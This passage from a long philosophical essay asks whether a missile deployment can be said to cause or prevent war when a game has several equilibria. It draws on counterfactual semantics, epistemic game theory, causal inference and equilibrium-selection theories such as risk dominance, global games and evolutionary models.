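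The comparison changes both the policy, from sending everyone to a lottery, and whether the firm knows the policy in advance. But the paper also gives a figure for announcing the original policy. If the worker always goes to university and the firm knows this in advance, the expected utility is 7/2, again a single value. The announcement therefore removes the range of answers.

The change fixes the worker's policy, so the firm's best policy no longer depends on a guess about a choice that itself depends on the firm. An announcement that changes only the payoffs may leave this circular dependence in place.

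### A secret deployment and an announced one

The missile deployment changes the payoffs but leaves both states free to choose. Suppose first that it is completely secret, so that nobody on either side who decides whether to attack knows about it. Both states then choose as they would have with *t* at 2, so the deployment doesn't change whether they are at peace or at war. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of an attack stays at 0.84. The deployment therefore does not lead to war in the but-for sense, and we can conclude this without a selection rule.

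In a more realistic case, the owner knows the secret and the rival does not. Mishra and colleagues extended causal games to cases where each player sees only some of the changes. The analyst first finds the uninformed player's policy, then makes the change, and then lets the informed player respond.

If the rival is holding fire, the owner gets 5 from holding fire and 4 from attacking, so peace continues. If the rival is attacking, the owner attacks too, as it would have done without the missiles. The deployment makes a difference only if the rival is choosing at random, holding fire with probability 0.4. The owner then gets 2 on average from holding fire and 2.8 from attacking, so it attacks, and the chance of conflict rises from 0.84 to 1. If the missiles raised *t* to 6, the owner would also attack a rival that was holding fire, so the secret deployment would lead to conflict where there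 would otherwise have been peace.

With *t* at 6, an observer who did not know the rival's policy could not say whether the secret deployment would lead to war. But the question has an answer, and a spy who discovered the policy could give it. The rival's policy is already set, and it is the same with or without the missiles because the rival doesn't know about them.

If the deployment is announced, however, both states learn that *t* has risen to 4 and choose again, and either peace or war would be a rational response. We can no longer infer what the rival will do after the deployment from what it would have done without it. All four pairings of peace and war are possible again unless we add an assumption about how the states move from one game to the other.

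Telling only one player about a change can leave the players worse off, even if the change is a reward. Mishra and colleagues imagine a sadistic designer who wants two prisoners, Alice and Bob, to spend as long as possible in jail. Each gets two years if both betray the other and one year if both stay silent. If only one betrays, the betrayer goes free and the other gets five years. Both normally betray, for a total of four years. The designer now tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both stay silent. Mutual silence is an equilibrium of the game that Alice thinks she is playing, while Bob still betrays. If Alice is equally likely to choose either action, the expected total rises to 4.5 years. (The equal chances are themselves an assumption about selection. Their general algorithm also chooses among equilibria uniformly at random.)

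### Cyclic causal models and settable systems

Causal models without players can also have several solutions if they are cyclic, meaning that variables can depend on each other in a loop. Let *A* be 1 if one state attacks and 0 if it holds fire, and define *B* the same way for the other state. With *t* at 4 and no random choice, each state does what it expects the other to do, so the equations are *A* = *B* and *B* = *A*. Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) solve them. If something forces the first state to attack, the equations become *A* = 1 and *B* = *A*, and the only solution is war, (1, 1).

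Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*, explain that a cyclic model may have no solution or may allow several probability distributions, "which leads to ambiguity". They also point out that a model with a unique solution may no longer have one after an intervention. For example, if mutual attack at first gave each state −1, peace would be the only equilibrium. A change in weapons that produced the payoffs of the missile example with *t* at 4 would then end that uniqueness. Much of their work is about the conditions under which a model has exactly one solution.

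Settable systems avoid the ambiguity by including more detail. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) extends the standard causal model to cover optimisation, equilibrium and learning. According to Hammond and colleagues, these models specify how agents choose their actions and how one equilibrium emerges from several. For the missile example, one might specify that each government starts from what the other did last year and then adjusts. With *t* at 4, two states at peace would stay at peace, and two states at war would stay at war. The question then has a single answer because the procedure and the starting point determine which equilibrium occurs. The extra detail is an improvement if there is evidence that governments behave this way, but otherwise the procedure is just another selection rule.

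*Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) makes the selection rule a separate part of the model, alongside the players and their payoffs, so one can intervene on the rule itself. With *t* held at 4, replacing a rule that picks peace with one that picks war leads to war, although no weapon or payoff has changed. This suggests that a change in how the states settle on an equilibrium could sometimes cause a war, and a model without a selection rule cannot represent this cause.

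### Whether a set of answers is itself an answer

One could object that the question has a determinate answer, the set {0, 0.56, 1}, and that the only mistake was to expect a single number. The set follows from the payoffs, so everyone who calculates it correctly will get the same result.

The objection is right about part of the question. The set settles that war is possible but not certain after the deployment, which is all that the every-equilibrium and some-equilibrium senses require. However, it doesn't settle which of its members will occur. Similarly, if we know only that *x*² = 4, we know that *x* is either 2 or −2, but not whether it is positive. In the but-for sense, the possible verdicts on an announced deployment are that it causes war, prevents war or makes no difference. That list is definite, but it includes every position in the original dispute.

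The set also depends on which equilibria we count, as Mishra and colleagues show with the hiring game. They ask whether moving the game to a hypothetical town where everyone is hard-working passes their test for the worker's chance of a job. It does, because the worker is certain to get the job in every equilibrium there. Leaving the game where it is also passes if the players cannot choose at random, since the job is already certain in every equilibrium. But if the players can choose at random, the original game has an equilibrium in which the worker's chance is only 9/10, so leaving the game where it is fails.

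Evidence can narrow the set of possible answers. In the original hiring game, the worker's expected utility could be 5, 4 or 7/2. Seeing the worker at university rules out the equilibrium in which workers never go, which leaves only 4 and 7/2. Similarly, the absence of general war after the Thor and Jupiter deployments ruled out some possible verdicts on those deployments.

A government that has to decide in advance has no such evidence. The lowest and highest chances of war are 0 and 1 whether or not it deploys the missiles. The two sets differ only in the mixed equilibrium, where war is less likely with the missiles, and that is a weak reason to deploy them. If *t* were 6, the sets would be more useful, because the chance of war would be 1 with the missiles and might be 0 without them.

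## Whether there is a fact about what others would have done

According to P2, rationality requires only that the others' responses form some equilibrium. A critic can accept this and still reject the conclusion. The Soviet leaders responding to the Thor and Jupiter bases had particular beliefs, habits and plans, which may have determined what they would do even though a payoff table leaves them out. There would then be a fact about whether the bases would lead to war, though it would be hard to find out.

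The philosopher Robert Stalnaker took a similar view of games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) quotes him comparing the acts of other agents to chance events and natural disasters, "just facts about an uncertain world". Facts about what the Soviet leaders did are easy to accept, but the critic also needs facts about what they would have done without the missiles, and philosophers disagree about what could make claims of this second kind true.

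### Lewis and Stalnaker on counterfactuals

A counterfactual is a statement about what would happen, or would have happened, in a hypothetical case, such as "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". Arguably the most popular account among philosophers comes from David Lewis and Stalnaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes it in detail. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C happens in all of the closest worlds where A happens. To judge "had they not deployed, there would have been peace", we ask whether there is peace in all of the worlds without the missiles that are otherwise closest to ours.

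Lewis first measured closeness by overall similarity, and Kit Fine found a problem with this. In his example, President Nixon had a button that would start a nuclear war and never pressed it. It seems true that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses the button and a short circuit stops the missiles is much more like ours than a world where the war happens.

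Lewis replied by ranking the criteria for similarity between possible worlds. The most important is to avoid large violations of natural law, the second is to keep the region that exactly matches our world as large as possible, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate similarity in other particular facts counts for little or nothing.

Under this ranking, if war followed the deployment, a historian can't argue that a world without missiles is closer to ours simply because it also contains a war. The closest worlds share our history until about the time of the decision to deploy, so they contain the same governments with the same beliefs about each other. This helps the critic, because if those beliefs determine what the governments do, the closest worlds are either all peaceful or all at war, even though the payoffs allow both.

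But the shared history may not determine the outcome, so that some of the closest worlds are peaceful and others are at war. Lewis and Stalnaker treat such ties differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains the difference with an example about two composers, the Frenchman Bizet and the Italian Verdi. One might say that if they had been compatriots, Bizet would have been Italian, or that Verdi would have been French. Lewis thought neither statement was true, because worlds where both are Italian are as close as worlds where both are French.

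Stalnaker held that there is always a single closest world. This commits him to conditional excluded middle, the principle that either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. In the example of the composers, he said that "closest" is vague and can be made precise in several ways, each of which picks one world. A statement is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise indeterminate.

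Suppose that war followed the deployment, and that the closest worlds without the missiles are tied between peace and war.

| If they had not deployed, there would have been | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| peace | False | Indeterminate |
| war | False | Indeterminate |
| either peace or war | True | True |

Lewis's account does not clearly defeat the argument for indeterminacy. It gives every statement in the table a truth value, but the verdict on the deployment then depends on how we read P1, which requires that war "would not have followed the alternative". If this means that there would have been peace, it is false, and the deployment did not lead to war. If it means only that "there would have been war" is false, it is true, and the deployment passes the test.

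Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, agrees with Lewis and uses this distinction between denying a whole conditional and denying its second half to defend the principle that every statement is true or false. The defence may succeed, but a government that wants to know whether it caused the war still gets two answers. On Stalnaker's account, the two readings are equivalent, and it is indeterminate whether the missiles led to war, but it is determinate that they did not prevent one, because war followed.

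People's judgements of probability favour Stalnaker. Most speakers say there is a 50 per cent chance that a fair coin nobody flipped would have landed heads if flipped, and they presumably say the same about tails. The two statements can't both be true, so these answers imply a 100 per cent chance that one of them is. On Lewis's account, both are false. Similarly, a historian who thinks it 70 per cent likely that there would have been peace without the bases will usually give the other 30 per cent to war. Mandelkern uses judgements of this kind to argue for conditional excluded middle in *Talking about worlds*.

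Ordinary language seems to support the principle. "No one would decline if we invited them" sounds equivalent to "everyone would not decline if we invited them", as the principle predicts. Todd, Rabern and Schwarz re-examine this linguistic evidence in *Illusions of Commutativity* and point out that the principle suggests there is a fact about how every unflipped coin would have landed. That is a strong conclusion to draw from how people talk. Stalnaker accepts the principle and still leaves ties indeterminate, so the critic cannot use the principle alone to show that there is a fact about what the Soviet leaders would have done.

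### What common belief in rationality leaves open

The critic might hope that specifying the players' beliefs as well as the game will settle how they respond. Epistemic game theory, which took shape in the 1980s, studies what players believe about each other's choices and beliefs. One of its central assumptions is common belief in rationality, meaning that every player is rational, believes the others are, believes the others believe this, and so on without end. In a two-player game, the strategies compatible with this assumption are called rationalizable.

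In the missile example with *t* at 4, both strategies are rationalizable. A government can hold fire because it expects the other to hold fire, since it thinks the other expects the same of it, and so on. It can also attack because it expects the other to attack, with the same kind of chain of beliefs behind that expectation. Both chains are consistent, and common belief in rationality does not guarantee that the two governments have the same one, so one may hold fire while the other attacks.

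Conflict can arise in this way even when none of the equilibria without random choice involve it. In the rival-claimants game, both players may claim because each expects the other to defer. So P2 is too strong if it means that rational players always reach an equilibrium.

Equilibrium theory usually assumes that players' beliefs about each other are correct, without explaining how they came to be correct. When there are several equilibria, each has its own set of beliefs that would be correct if everyone held them, so a player can't be certain what the others think it believes. For example, a government willing to hold fire can't deduce that its rival expects it to do so.

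To get further, we have to model how the players form their beliefs. Suppose they have a theory of counterfactuals, meaning principles for working out what would follow if someone made an unexpected move. They can use it to rule out some equilibria. If both players had the same theory, and each could attribute it to the other, their beliefs would eventually converge. The critic could then answer the argument for indeterminacy by pointing to a fact about what the other player would have done. But that fact would depend on how these two players reason, and two other players with the same payoffs might reason differently.

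Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, observes that counterfactual possibilities are implicit in the cells of a payoff table. A player who deliberates has to consider what each choice would cause, what the others might believe about its effects, and how their possible actions might change the player's own beliefs. For instance, when player 1 defers to avoid a clash, the equilibrium depends on what would have happened if player 1 had made a claim instead.

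The war equilibrium also depends on the counterfactual that the rival would still attack if a government held fire. Game theorists traditionally assume that a change in one player's strategy does not affect the others' choices. Suppose instead that a government thinks a decision to hold fire would leak with probability *r*, and that its rival would then hold fire too. Holding fire is worth 5*r* on average, and attacking is worth 2 if the rival attacks. If *r* is above 0.4, the government should hold fire, so a different belief about what the rival would do removes the reason for war without changing the payoffs.

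### Three opponents

The critic can put the objection in terms of dispositions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and on a simple analysis this means it would break if dropped. Philosophers have found counterexamples to this definition, but few doubt that dispositions and counterfactuals are closely connected. A government might likewise be disposed to attack, or to hold fire, if missiles appeared near its border, though whether it has either disposition depends on the government.

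Suppose the rival has a written war plan to attack if the missiles arrive and otherwise hold fire. Its officers are loyal, and its leaders would not reconsider. If the other state would also hold fire without the missiles, the deployment leads to war in the but-for sense. The plan doesn't have to be part of an equilibrium, or even wise, but it does have to cover both cases, because a plan only for responding to missiles doesn't establish that there would be peace without them. How firm the fact is also depends on how willing the leaders are to carry out the plan, and many governments have plans that they would abandon in a real crisis.

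Suppose the rival's leaders have never thought about missiles near their border. There may still be a fact about what they would do, because that depends only on whether their confidence in the other state is above or below a threshold, which is 0.4 without the missiles and 2/3 with them. There is such a fact if every realistic way of thinking the matter through would leave their confidence on the same side of the threshold.

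It is doubtful that there is a fact about what the leaders would have done if their decision would have depended on details that the question leaves out, such as which adviser spoke first or how the news reached them. Some of the closest possible worlds with missiles would then contain an attack and others would not, and Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about such ties. There might still be a fact about the chance of an attack, if the leaders' deliberations resemble a lottery with stable odds.

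The hardest case for the critic is a rival whose response depends on what it expects us to do. With *t* at 4, such a rival will hold fire if it is more than 2/3 confident that we will hold fire, and we will do the same if we are that confident about the rival. We could know both dispositions perfectly and still not know what either side would do, because each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, and the dispositions are consistent with both mutual restraint and mutual attack.

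There can still be a fact about what the governments would have done, despite this regress of expectations, because real people stop reasoning somewhere. Suppose each government begins with a guess that the other is 50 per cent likely to hold fire, chooses its best response, and assumes that the other has reasoned in the same way. Both then hold fire if the missiles are not deployed and attack if they are, so the deployment leads to war. If the first guess is 80 per cent instead, both hold fire whether or not the missiles are deployed. Where governments have a first guess and a habit of stopping at some point, there is a fact about what they would do, though they may not know it. The regress rules out such a fact only if the governments have nothing but their reasoning to go on, since that reasoning supports either outcome equally well.

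A historian can treat both governments' guesses as part of the past, but a government that is still deciding whether to deploy can't. Its rival's response depends partly on whether the rival expects it to attack after deploying, and the government may not have decided that yet. It therefore can't find out how the rival would respond before choosing its own policy.

### Hájek's argument that most counterfactuals are false

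The critic assumes that ordinary counterfactuals are often true. Hájek denies this in *Most Counterfactuals are False*. According to quantum mechanics, if I were in my office, there would be a tiny chance that all the air molecules would tunnel outside. Since they might tunnel outside, it seems wrong to say that I would breathe normally. Nearly all everyday counterfactuals have a similar small chance of failing, so on Hájek's view nearly all of them are false.

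By the same reasoning, "had they not deployed, there would have been peace" is false if there was any chance of war without the missiles, for example through a false alarm. The argument also applies when war is the only equilibrium. If *t* rises to 6, every rational government attacks, but a real government might not, so "war would follow" is also false. Hájek's argument therefore doesn't distinguish games with several equilibria from games with one, and anyone who accepts it needs another way to state the difference. One way is to use chances. It could be true that war would have had a 99 per cent chance with *t* at 6, whereas with *t* at 4 the payoffs don't determine how likely war would have been.

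Philosophers have tried to block the argument at different steps. Karen Lewis argues that when we say "I would breathe normally", the context excludes remote possibilities such as tunnelling. Her critics reply that she must either deny what physics implies about the chance of tunnelling, or deny that a chance of something means it might happen. Even if Lewis's answer works for tunnelling, it helps little with the missiles, because a war that is an equilibrium isn't a remote possibility we can ignore.

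Hannes Leitgeb allows a counterfactual to be true if the chance of the outcome is high enough. This has an awkward consequence. Suppose 90 per cent is enough and that, without the missiles, each of the next ten years would have had an independent 95 per cent chance of peace. Then, for each year, it is true that there would have been peace. But the chance of peace in all ten is only about 60 per cent, so it isn't true that there would have been peace throughout.

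Stefánsson (2017) proposes instead that counterfactuals are made true by "counterfacts", primitive facts about what would have happened that nobody can observe. On this view, a small chance of war does not make "there would have been peace" false, though it may prevent us from knowing that it is true. The critic wants this result, because the question about the missiles would then have an answer even if the opponent had never thought about them. The drawback is that the view requires many facts that no war plan, belief or habit explains. In a more modest reply, Alexander Kocurek argues that Hájek's reasoning shows at most that ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, not false, which is close to Stalnaker's treatment of ties.

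### Obligation and regret without a fact

If there is sometimes no fact about what an opponent would have done, we need to know what a government ought to do in such cases. We usually distinguish what a person ought to do given the evidence from what they ought to do given the merits of the options. If a respectable doctor unknowingly gives you poisonous pills, you ought to take them in the first sense and throw them away in the second. Hare (2011), in *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter*, argues that the second sense contains two ideas, what an omniscient, rational being with appropriate interests would want you to do and what there is most reason to do, and that these sometimes differ.

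The difference could matter in the missile case. Suppose a government is going to hold back, and there is no fact about whether deploying would lead to war, only a 60 per cent chance. An omniscient adviser knows the chance but can't know the outcome of deploying, because there isn't one. The 60 per cent chance may still be a strong reason to hold back. A defender of counterfacts would reply that the omniscient adviser does know what would happen, so the case is like that of the pills, where the government only lacks information that someone else could have.

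In *No fact of the middle*, Khoo uses regret to argue against such hidden facts. He calls them "middle facts", meaning truths about what would have happened that no facts of other kinds entail. He argues that if they existed, we would not know them, and so we would sometimes not know whether regret was fitting when we clearly do know. For example, a government that took a 90 per cent risk of war for a trivial gain, and got a war, surely has reason to regret it without first discovering whether there would have been peace otherwise. Khoo recognises that an unflipped fair coin is a problem for his view, since we readily say that it might well have landed heads.

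The same point limits what the critic would gain by showing that there is a hidden fact about how a rival would have responded. A government could not use that fact when deciding, and others could not use it to judge the decision. Both would have to rely on the plans, beliefs and chances they could find evidence for.

### Causal inference without conditional excluded middle

The Rubin causal model, which medical researchers and economists use to estimate the effects of treatments, seems to assume that there is a fact in each case. *The Logic of Counterfactuals and the Epistemology of Causal Inference* (Lin 2024) explains the model with cards. Each person has two cards, one showing whether they would recover with a treatment and the other showing whether they would recover without it. We can turn over only one. Because each card has a definite answer, the model assumes conditional excluded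 middle. The model underpinned work that won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Economics, so Lin considers whether its success is a reason to believe the principle.

The principle does real work in the standard method. Suppose researchers offer a drug to a randomly chosen half of a group. Of those who get the offer, 70 per cent take the drug and 60 per cent recover. Of the rest, 20 per cent obtain the drug anyway and 50 per cent recover. Assume that nobody would take the drug only if they did not get the offer, and that the offer affects recovery only through the drug. Then 30 per cent would never take it and 20 per cent would always take it. Conditional excluded middle implies that everyone else, 50 per cent of the group, would take it if and only if they got the offer. The average effect on these people is

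(0.60 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.2,

so the drug raises their recovery rate by 20 percentage points.

Lin then replaces each card with a shuffled deck. A person might have a deck in which 80 per cent of the cards show recovery, and nature draws one only if the person takes the drug. There is now a fact about each person's chance of recovery, but not necessarily about which card nature would have drawn. Lin proves that, under corresponding assumptions, the same formula still estimates a causal effect. This effect is the average change in people's chances of recovery, with more weight on those whose chance of taking the drug rises more when they are offered it. Researchers can therefore keep their procedure and their result of 0.2 without assuming conditional excluded middle, though Lin notes that they may still believe it.

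The two-card version closely matches the missile example, where one card would show peace or war with the missiles and the other peace or war without them. Decks suit a case where the opponent has not yet thought about the matter. If 30 per cent of the cards in the "missiles" deck show war, compared with 10 per cent in the "no missiles" deck, the deployment raises the chance of war by 20 percentage points, whichever cards would have been drawn.

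Two difficulties remain. Rubin's model assumes that one person's outcome doesn't depend on how researchers treat anyone else. This assumption fails for contagious diseases and for states that respond to each other, so an analyst would have to give the decks to each pair of rivals instead of to each state. The decks must also contain definite proportions of peace and war. An analyst might estimate these from past crises if governments form their expectations in a stable way, but if nothing about two rivals determines how likely each equilibrium is, there is no proportion to estimate.

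## Selection rules and the verdicts they produce

According to P4, nothing in the description of the situation determines whether the outcome is peace or war. Some game theorists, however, have tried to show that the payoffs alone determine which equilibrium rational players will reach. If they are right, anyone who knows the payoffs in the missile example can calculate whether the deployment leads to war.

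The reason for expecting a single answer goes back to Nash, who argued that a rational prediction should be unique and that players who know it should have no reason to depart from it. Van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic equilibrium* that this argument seems to work only if the theory selects one equilibrium in every game, so games with several equilibria are a serious problem for it.

Stricter versions of Nash equilibrium, called refinements, rule out some equilibria, such as those that depend on threats no rational player would carry out. In the missile example, they rule out neither peace nor war, because both are strict equilibria, meaning that a state which departs from either one alone does strictly worse. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) point out in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* that strict equilibria survive every established refinement.

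Recent work that starts from general principles leaves the same gap. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, require every solution of a game to include an equilibrium that fits backward induction, in which players reason from the end of the game to its beginning. They also require that adding irrelevant strategies or players not change the solutions. They prove that in nearly all games, any theory meeting these requirements must choose solutions that contain "stable" sets of equilibria, roughly those that survive small disturbances to the players' strategies. Stability itself meets the requirements. Both peace and war are stable in the missile example because both are strict equilibria, so choosing between them requires a further assumption.

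### Three rules and three verdicts

Payoff dominance picks the equilibrium that every player likes best. With or without the missiles, peace gives each state 5 and war gives each 2, so this rule picks peace and the deployment makes no difference.

Supporters of the rule can appeal to Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining. If the states could talk, they would agree on peace, and since both know this, they can act on it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson think this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. They ask whether you would accept a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. You would both gain if you both accepted, but accepting pays on average only if you are more than 90 per cent sure that the stranger will accept. They believe many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk.

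Risk dominance selects the action that has the higher expected payoff against an opponent equally likely to attack or hold fire. Holding fire is better without the missiles (2.5 versus 2) and attacking is better with them (3 versus 2.5), so under this rule the deployment causes war by changing the selected outcome from peace to war.

The switch happens at *t* = 3, where a state loses as much by unilaterally deviating from peace (5 − *t*) as by unilaterally deviating from war (2). Under this rule, a deployment that raised *t* from 2 to 2.9 would make no difference, while a much smaller increase from 2.9 to 3.1 would cause a war.

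A third possibility is that the states play the mixed equilibrium, in which the missiles reduce the chance of an attack.

| Selection rule | Without the missiles | With the missiles | Verdict on the deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | Peace | Peace | It makes no difference |
| Risk dominance | Peace | War | It causes war |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.84 chance of an attack | 0.56 chance of an attack | It makes war less likely |

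The mixed equilibrium gives this strange result because each state's probability of holding fire has to keep the *other* state indifferent between holding fire and attacking. The missiles make attacking more attractive, so a state stays indifferent only if its opponent becomes more likely to hold fire. This restores indifference because, with *t* at 4, an opponent that holds fire instead of attacking raises a state's payoff by 5 if that state holds fire, but by only 2 if it attacks. The calculation gives neither state a motive to hold fire more often.

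Echenique and Edlin proved that the equilibrium is also unstable, so many theorists discard it as a prediction for stag hunts. That leaves two rules, which produce different verdicts.

In the rival-claimants game, neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects an equilibrium. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they own the asset, so no equilibrium is best for both. The two ownership equilibria are also symmetric, so they are equally risky.

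### Harsanyi and Selten's theory

In a 1988 book, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the most ambitious attempt to select a single equilibrium in every game. They used both payoff dominance and risk dominance. Where the two conflict, they gave priority to payoff dominance, although, according to van Damme and Carlsson, they knew that its justification was questionable. The deployment makes no difference under this ranking but causes war under the opposite one.

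Harsanyi and Selten derived risk dominance from an account of how expectations form. At first, each state knows that the outcome will be either peace or war, but not which. An outside observer assumes that the probability each state assigns to the other holding fire is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that each state chooses its best response. A state holds fire if that probability is above 0.4 without the missiles and above 2/3 with them, so the observer predicts that it will hold fire with probability 0.6 without them and 1/3 with them.

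Because these predictions are not an equilibrium, Harsanyi and Selten suppose that the states start with them as beliefs about each other and gradually revise them, which they call the tracing procedure. In the missile example, one step is enough. Both states hold fire without the missiles, because a confidence of 0.6 is above the threshold, but both attack with the missiles, because a confidence of 1/3 is below it.

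Several rival theories also give this result for two players, but van Damme and Carlsson found that their results generally differ when there are more players. Suppose that three states play a version of the missile example in which holding fire yields 5 if both others hold fire and 0 otherwise, and attacking yields *t* if both others hold fire and 2 otherwise. Without the missiles, Harsanyi and Selten's observer again predicts that each state will hold fire with probability 0.6. The chance that both others do so is 0.36, so holding fire is worth 1.8 and attacking is worth 2. Risk dominance therefore selects war with or without the missiles.

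The economist Werner Güth proposed a rule in which each player treats all the others as acting alike. This reduces the three-state game to the two-state one, so his rule selects peace if the missiles are not deployed and war if they are. The two theories produce opposite verdicts on the same deployment, and both use only the payoffs.

Harsanyi later changed his approach. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he measured the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, used these measures to estimate a probability for every equilibrium, and selected the most probable one.

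### Global games

A stronger argument for risk dominance is based on real players never knowing the payoffs exactly. In a global game, each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, rational players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as these errors shrink towards zero.

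Suppose that attacking also brings each state an extra payoff *s*, whatever the other does, such as popularity at home if *s* is positive or disgrace if it is negative. The true value is 0, as in the original example, but neither state knows this. Each state initially considers every value of *s* over a wide range equally likely, then receives a private estimate that is slightly wrong.

With the missiles, a state that attacks instead of holding fire gains *s* − 1 if the other is friendly and *s* + 2 if the other is aggressive. Whatever the other does, attacking is better if *s* is above 1, and holding fire is better if *s* is below −2. Between these values, peace and war would both be equilibria if the states knew *s*.

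A state whose estimate is above 1 will attack. A state whose estimate is exactly 1 thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it puts the chance that the other will attack at one half or more. Its average gain from attacking is then at least 1.5, the midpoint of 0 and 3, so it attacks too. So does a state whose estimate is slightly below 1.

Both states can work this out, so the level above which a state is sure to attack moves down, and the argument repeats from the new level. A state whose estimate *x* is exactly at that level gains at least

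½(*x* − 1) + ½(*x* + 2) = *x* + ½

by attacking. This is positive until *x* falls to −½, where the process stops. The same reasoning works upwards from −2. A state with an estimate below −2 holds fire, which gives a state with a slightly higher estimate reason to hold fire, and so on until the estimate reaches −½.

The only strategy left is to attack if the estimate is above −½ and hold fire if it is below. The true value is 0, so both estimates are close to 0 and both states attack. The deployment causes war, because without the missiles the two gains are *s* − 3 and *s* + 2, the dividing line is +½, and both states hold fire.

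Smaller errors make each step smaller but don't change where the steps end. Even if both states are certain that *s* is nowhere near 1 or −2, the possibility of those values still determines what they do, because it affects what each thinks the other thinks. Small fears here reinforce each other until they become large, unlike in Schelling's model of surprise attack.

In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) draw the conclusion that most directly threatens P4. They argue that the apparent indeterminacy in many models comes from assuming, for simplicity, that the payoffs are common knowledge and that each player is certain what the others will do. Real players do not have to go through all the steps of reasoning, because in the games Morris and Shin study, the result is the same as if each player treated every possible split of the other players between the two actions as equally likely.

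### Populations that make mistakes

Evolutionary models reach a similar result without assuming that players reason about each other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) models a population whose members tend to adopt whatever is currently successful but sometimes "mutate" by doing something else. Peyton Young published a related model in the same year.

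Suppose 100 states play the missile example with each other every year. Each chooses its best response to what the others did the year before, but occasionally makes a mistake. Without the missiles, a state holds fire if more than 40 per cent of the others did so the year before. Turning peace into war therefore takes about 60 mistakes in the same year, while turning war into peace takes only about 40. If mistakes are rare, 60 at once are far less likely than 40, so in the long run the population is nearly always at peace. With the missiles, ending peace takes about 34 mistakes and ending war about 67, so the population is nearly always at war.

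Switching between equilibria may take too long to matter. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports Glenn Ellison's point that random errors can take an "incredibly long" time to cause a switch, but notes that the wait is shorter when a population can move by small steps. If each of the 100 states makes a mistake once in a hundred years on average, the chance of 34 mistakes in one year is less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. A population that was at peace when the missiles arrived would almost certainly still be at peace after billions of years. Smaller groups switch sooner, but for a large one the deployment makes no practical difference, even though the model selects war.

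### Why the theories agree

The best case against P4 is that these theories agree. Harsanyi and Selten's account of expectations, the theory based on small errors about payoffs, and the theory based on rare mistakes in a population all select peace when *t* is 2 and war when *t* is 4. One can reasonably argue that every real situation contains some doubt and some error, which the payoff table leaves out, and that including them makes the answer definite.

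All three approaches assume some form of symmetry. Harsanyi and Selten spread each state's confidence evenly from 0 to 1. In the global game, each state considers the other's estimate equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. In the evolutionary model, mistakes are equally common in peace and war. This is why the result of each approach depends on whether the trust that peace requires is above or below one half. The payoffs don't guarantee this symmetry, and without it the result can change.

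Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that suitable small mistake rates, which can depend on what the population is doing, can produce any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes. Theorists often interpret mistakes as experiments, and people who are doing well have less reason to experiment. Suppose that in the population with missiles, a mistake has a small probability *ε* when most states attack, but only *ε*³ when most hold fire. The 34 mistakes that end peace then have a probability of roughly *ε*¹⁰², while the 67 that end war have a probability of roughly *ε*⁶⁷. Peace is now much harder to end than war, so the model selects peace.

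Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull answered this by modelling players who can reduce their mistakes with effort. *Evolution with Endogenous Mutations* (2005) explains that such players make fewer mistakes in the risk-dominant equilibrium. With *t* at 4, a mistake lowers a state's payoff by 1 in peace and 2 in war, so the state has more reason to be careful in war, and the model selects war again. The payoff table doesn't determine whether departures from the best response are slips or experiments by states looking for something better. If they are slips, this is a good reply, but if they are experiments, Bergin and Lipman's assumption seems more natural.

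Public information can change which equilibrium is selected in a global game. Suppose that, in the missile example, both states read a published report suggesting that *s* is well below 0. A state whose private estimate is close to 0 will suspect that its estimate is too high and that the other state's is probably lower. If it becomes more than 2/3 sure that the other will hold fire, it will hold fire too. Yildiz (2024) shows in *Global Games* that varying the public information can select any equilibrium, even when the private errors are tiny.

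Several equilibria can also return if players learn about the situation from each other's policies, according to *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*. This matters for the missiles because a rival may treat their deployment as evidence of the owner's intentions. With more players or more actions, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, still find a single outcome as the errors vanish, but that outcome may depend on fine details of how the errors are distributed.

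### How small changes in beliefs can select either outcome

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) proves a theorem that makes this objection general. The paper illustrates it with a game that Ariel Rubinstein devised in 1989, in which two players exchange messages that may get lost. One can adapt the game to the missile example with *t* at 4.

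Suppose *s* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and only state 1 learns which. If *s* is 0, state 1's computer sends a message to state 2. State 2's computer confirms receipt, state 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a three in four chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when a message is lost.

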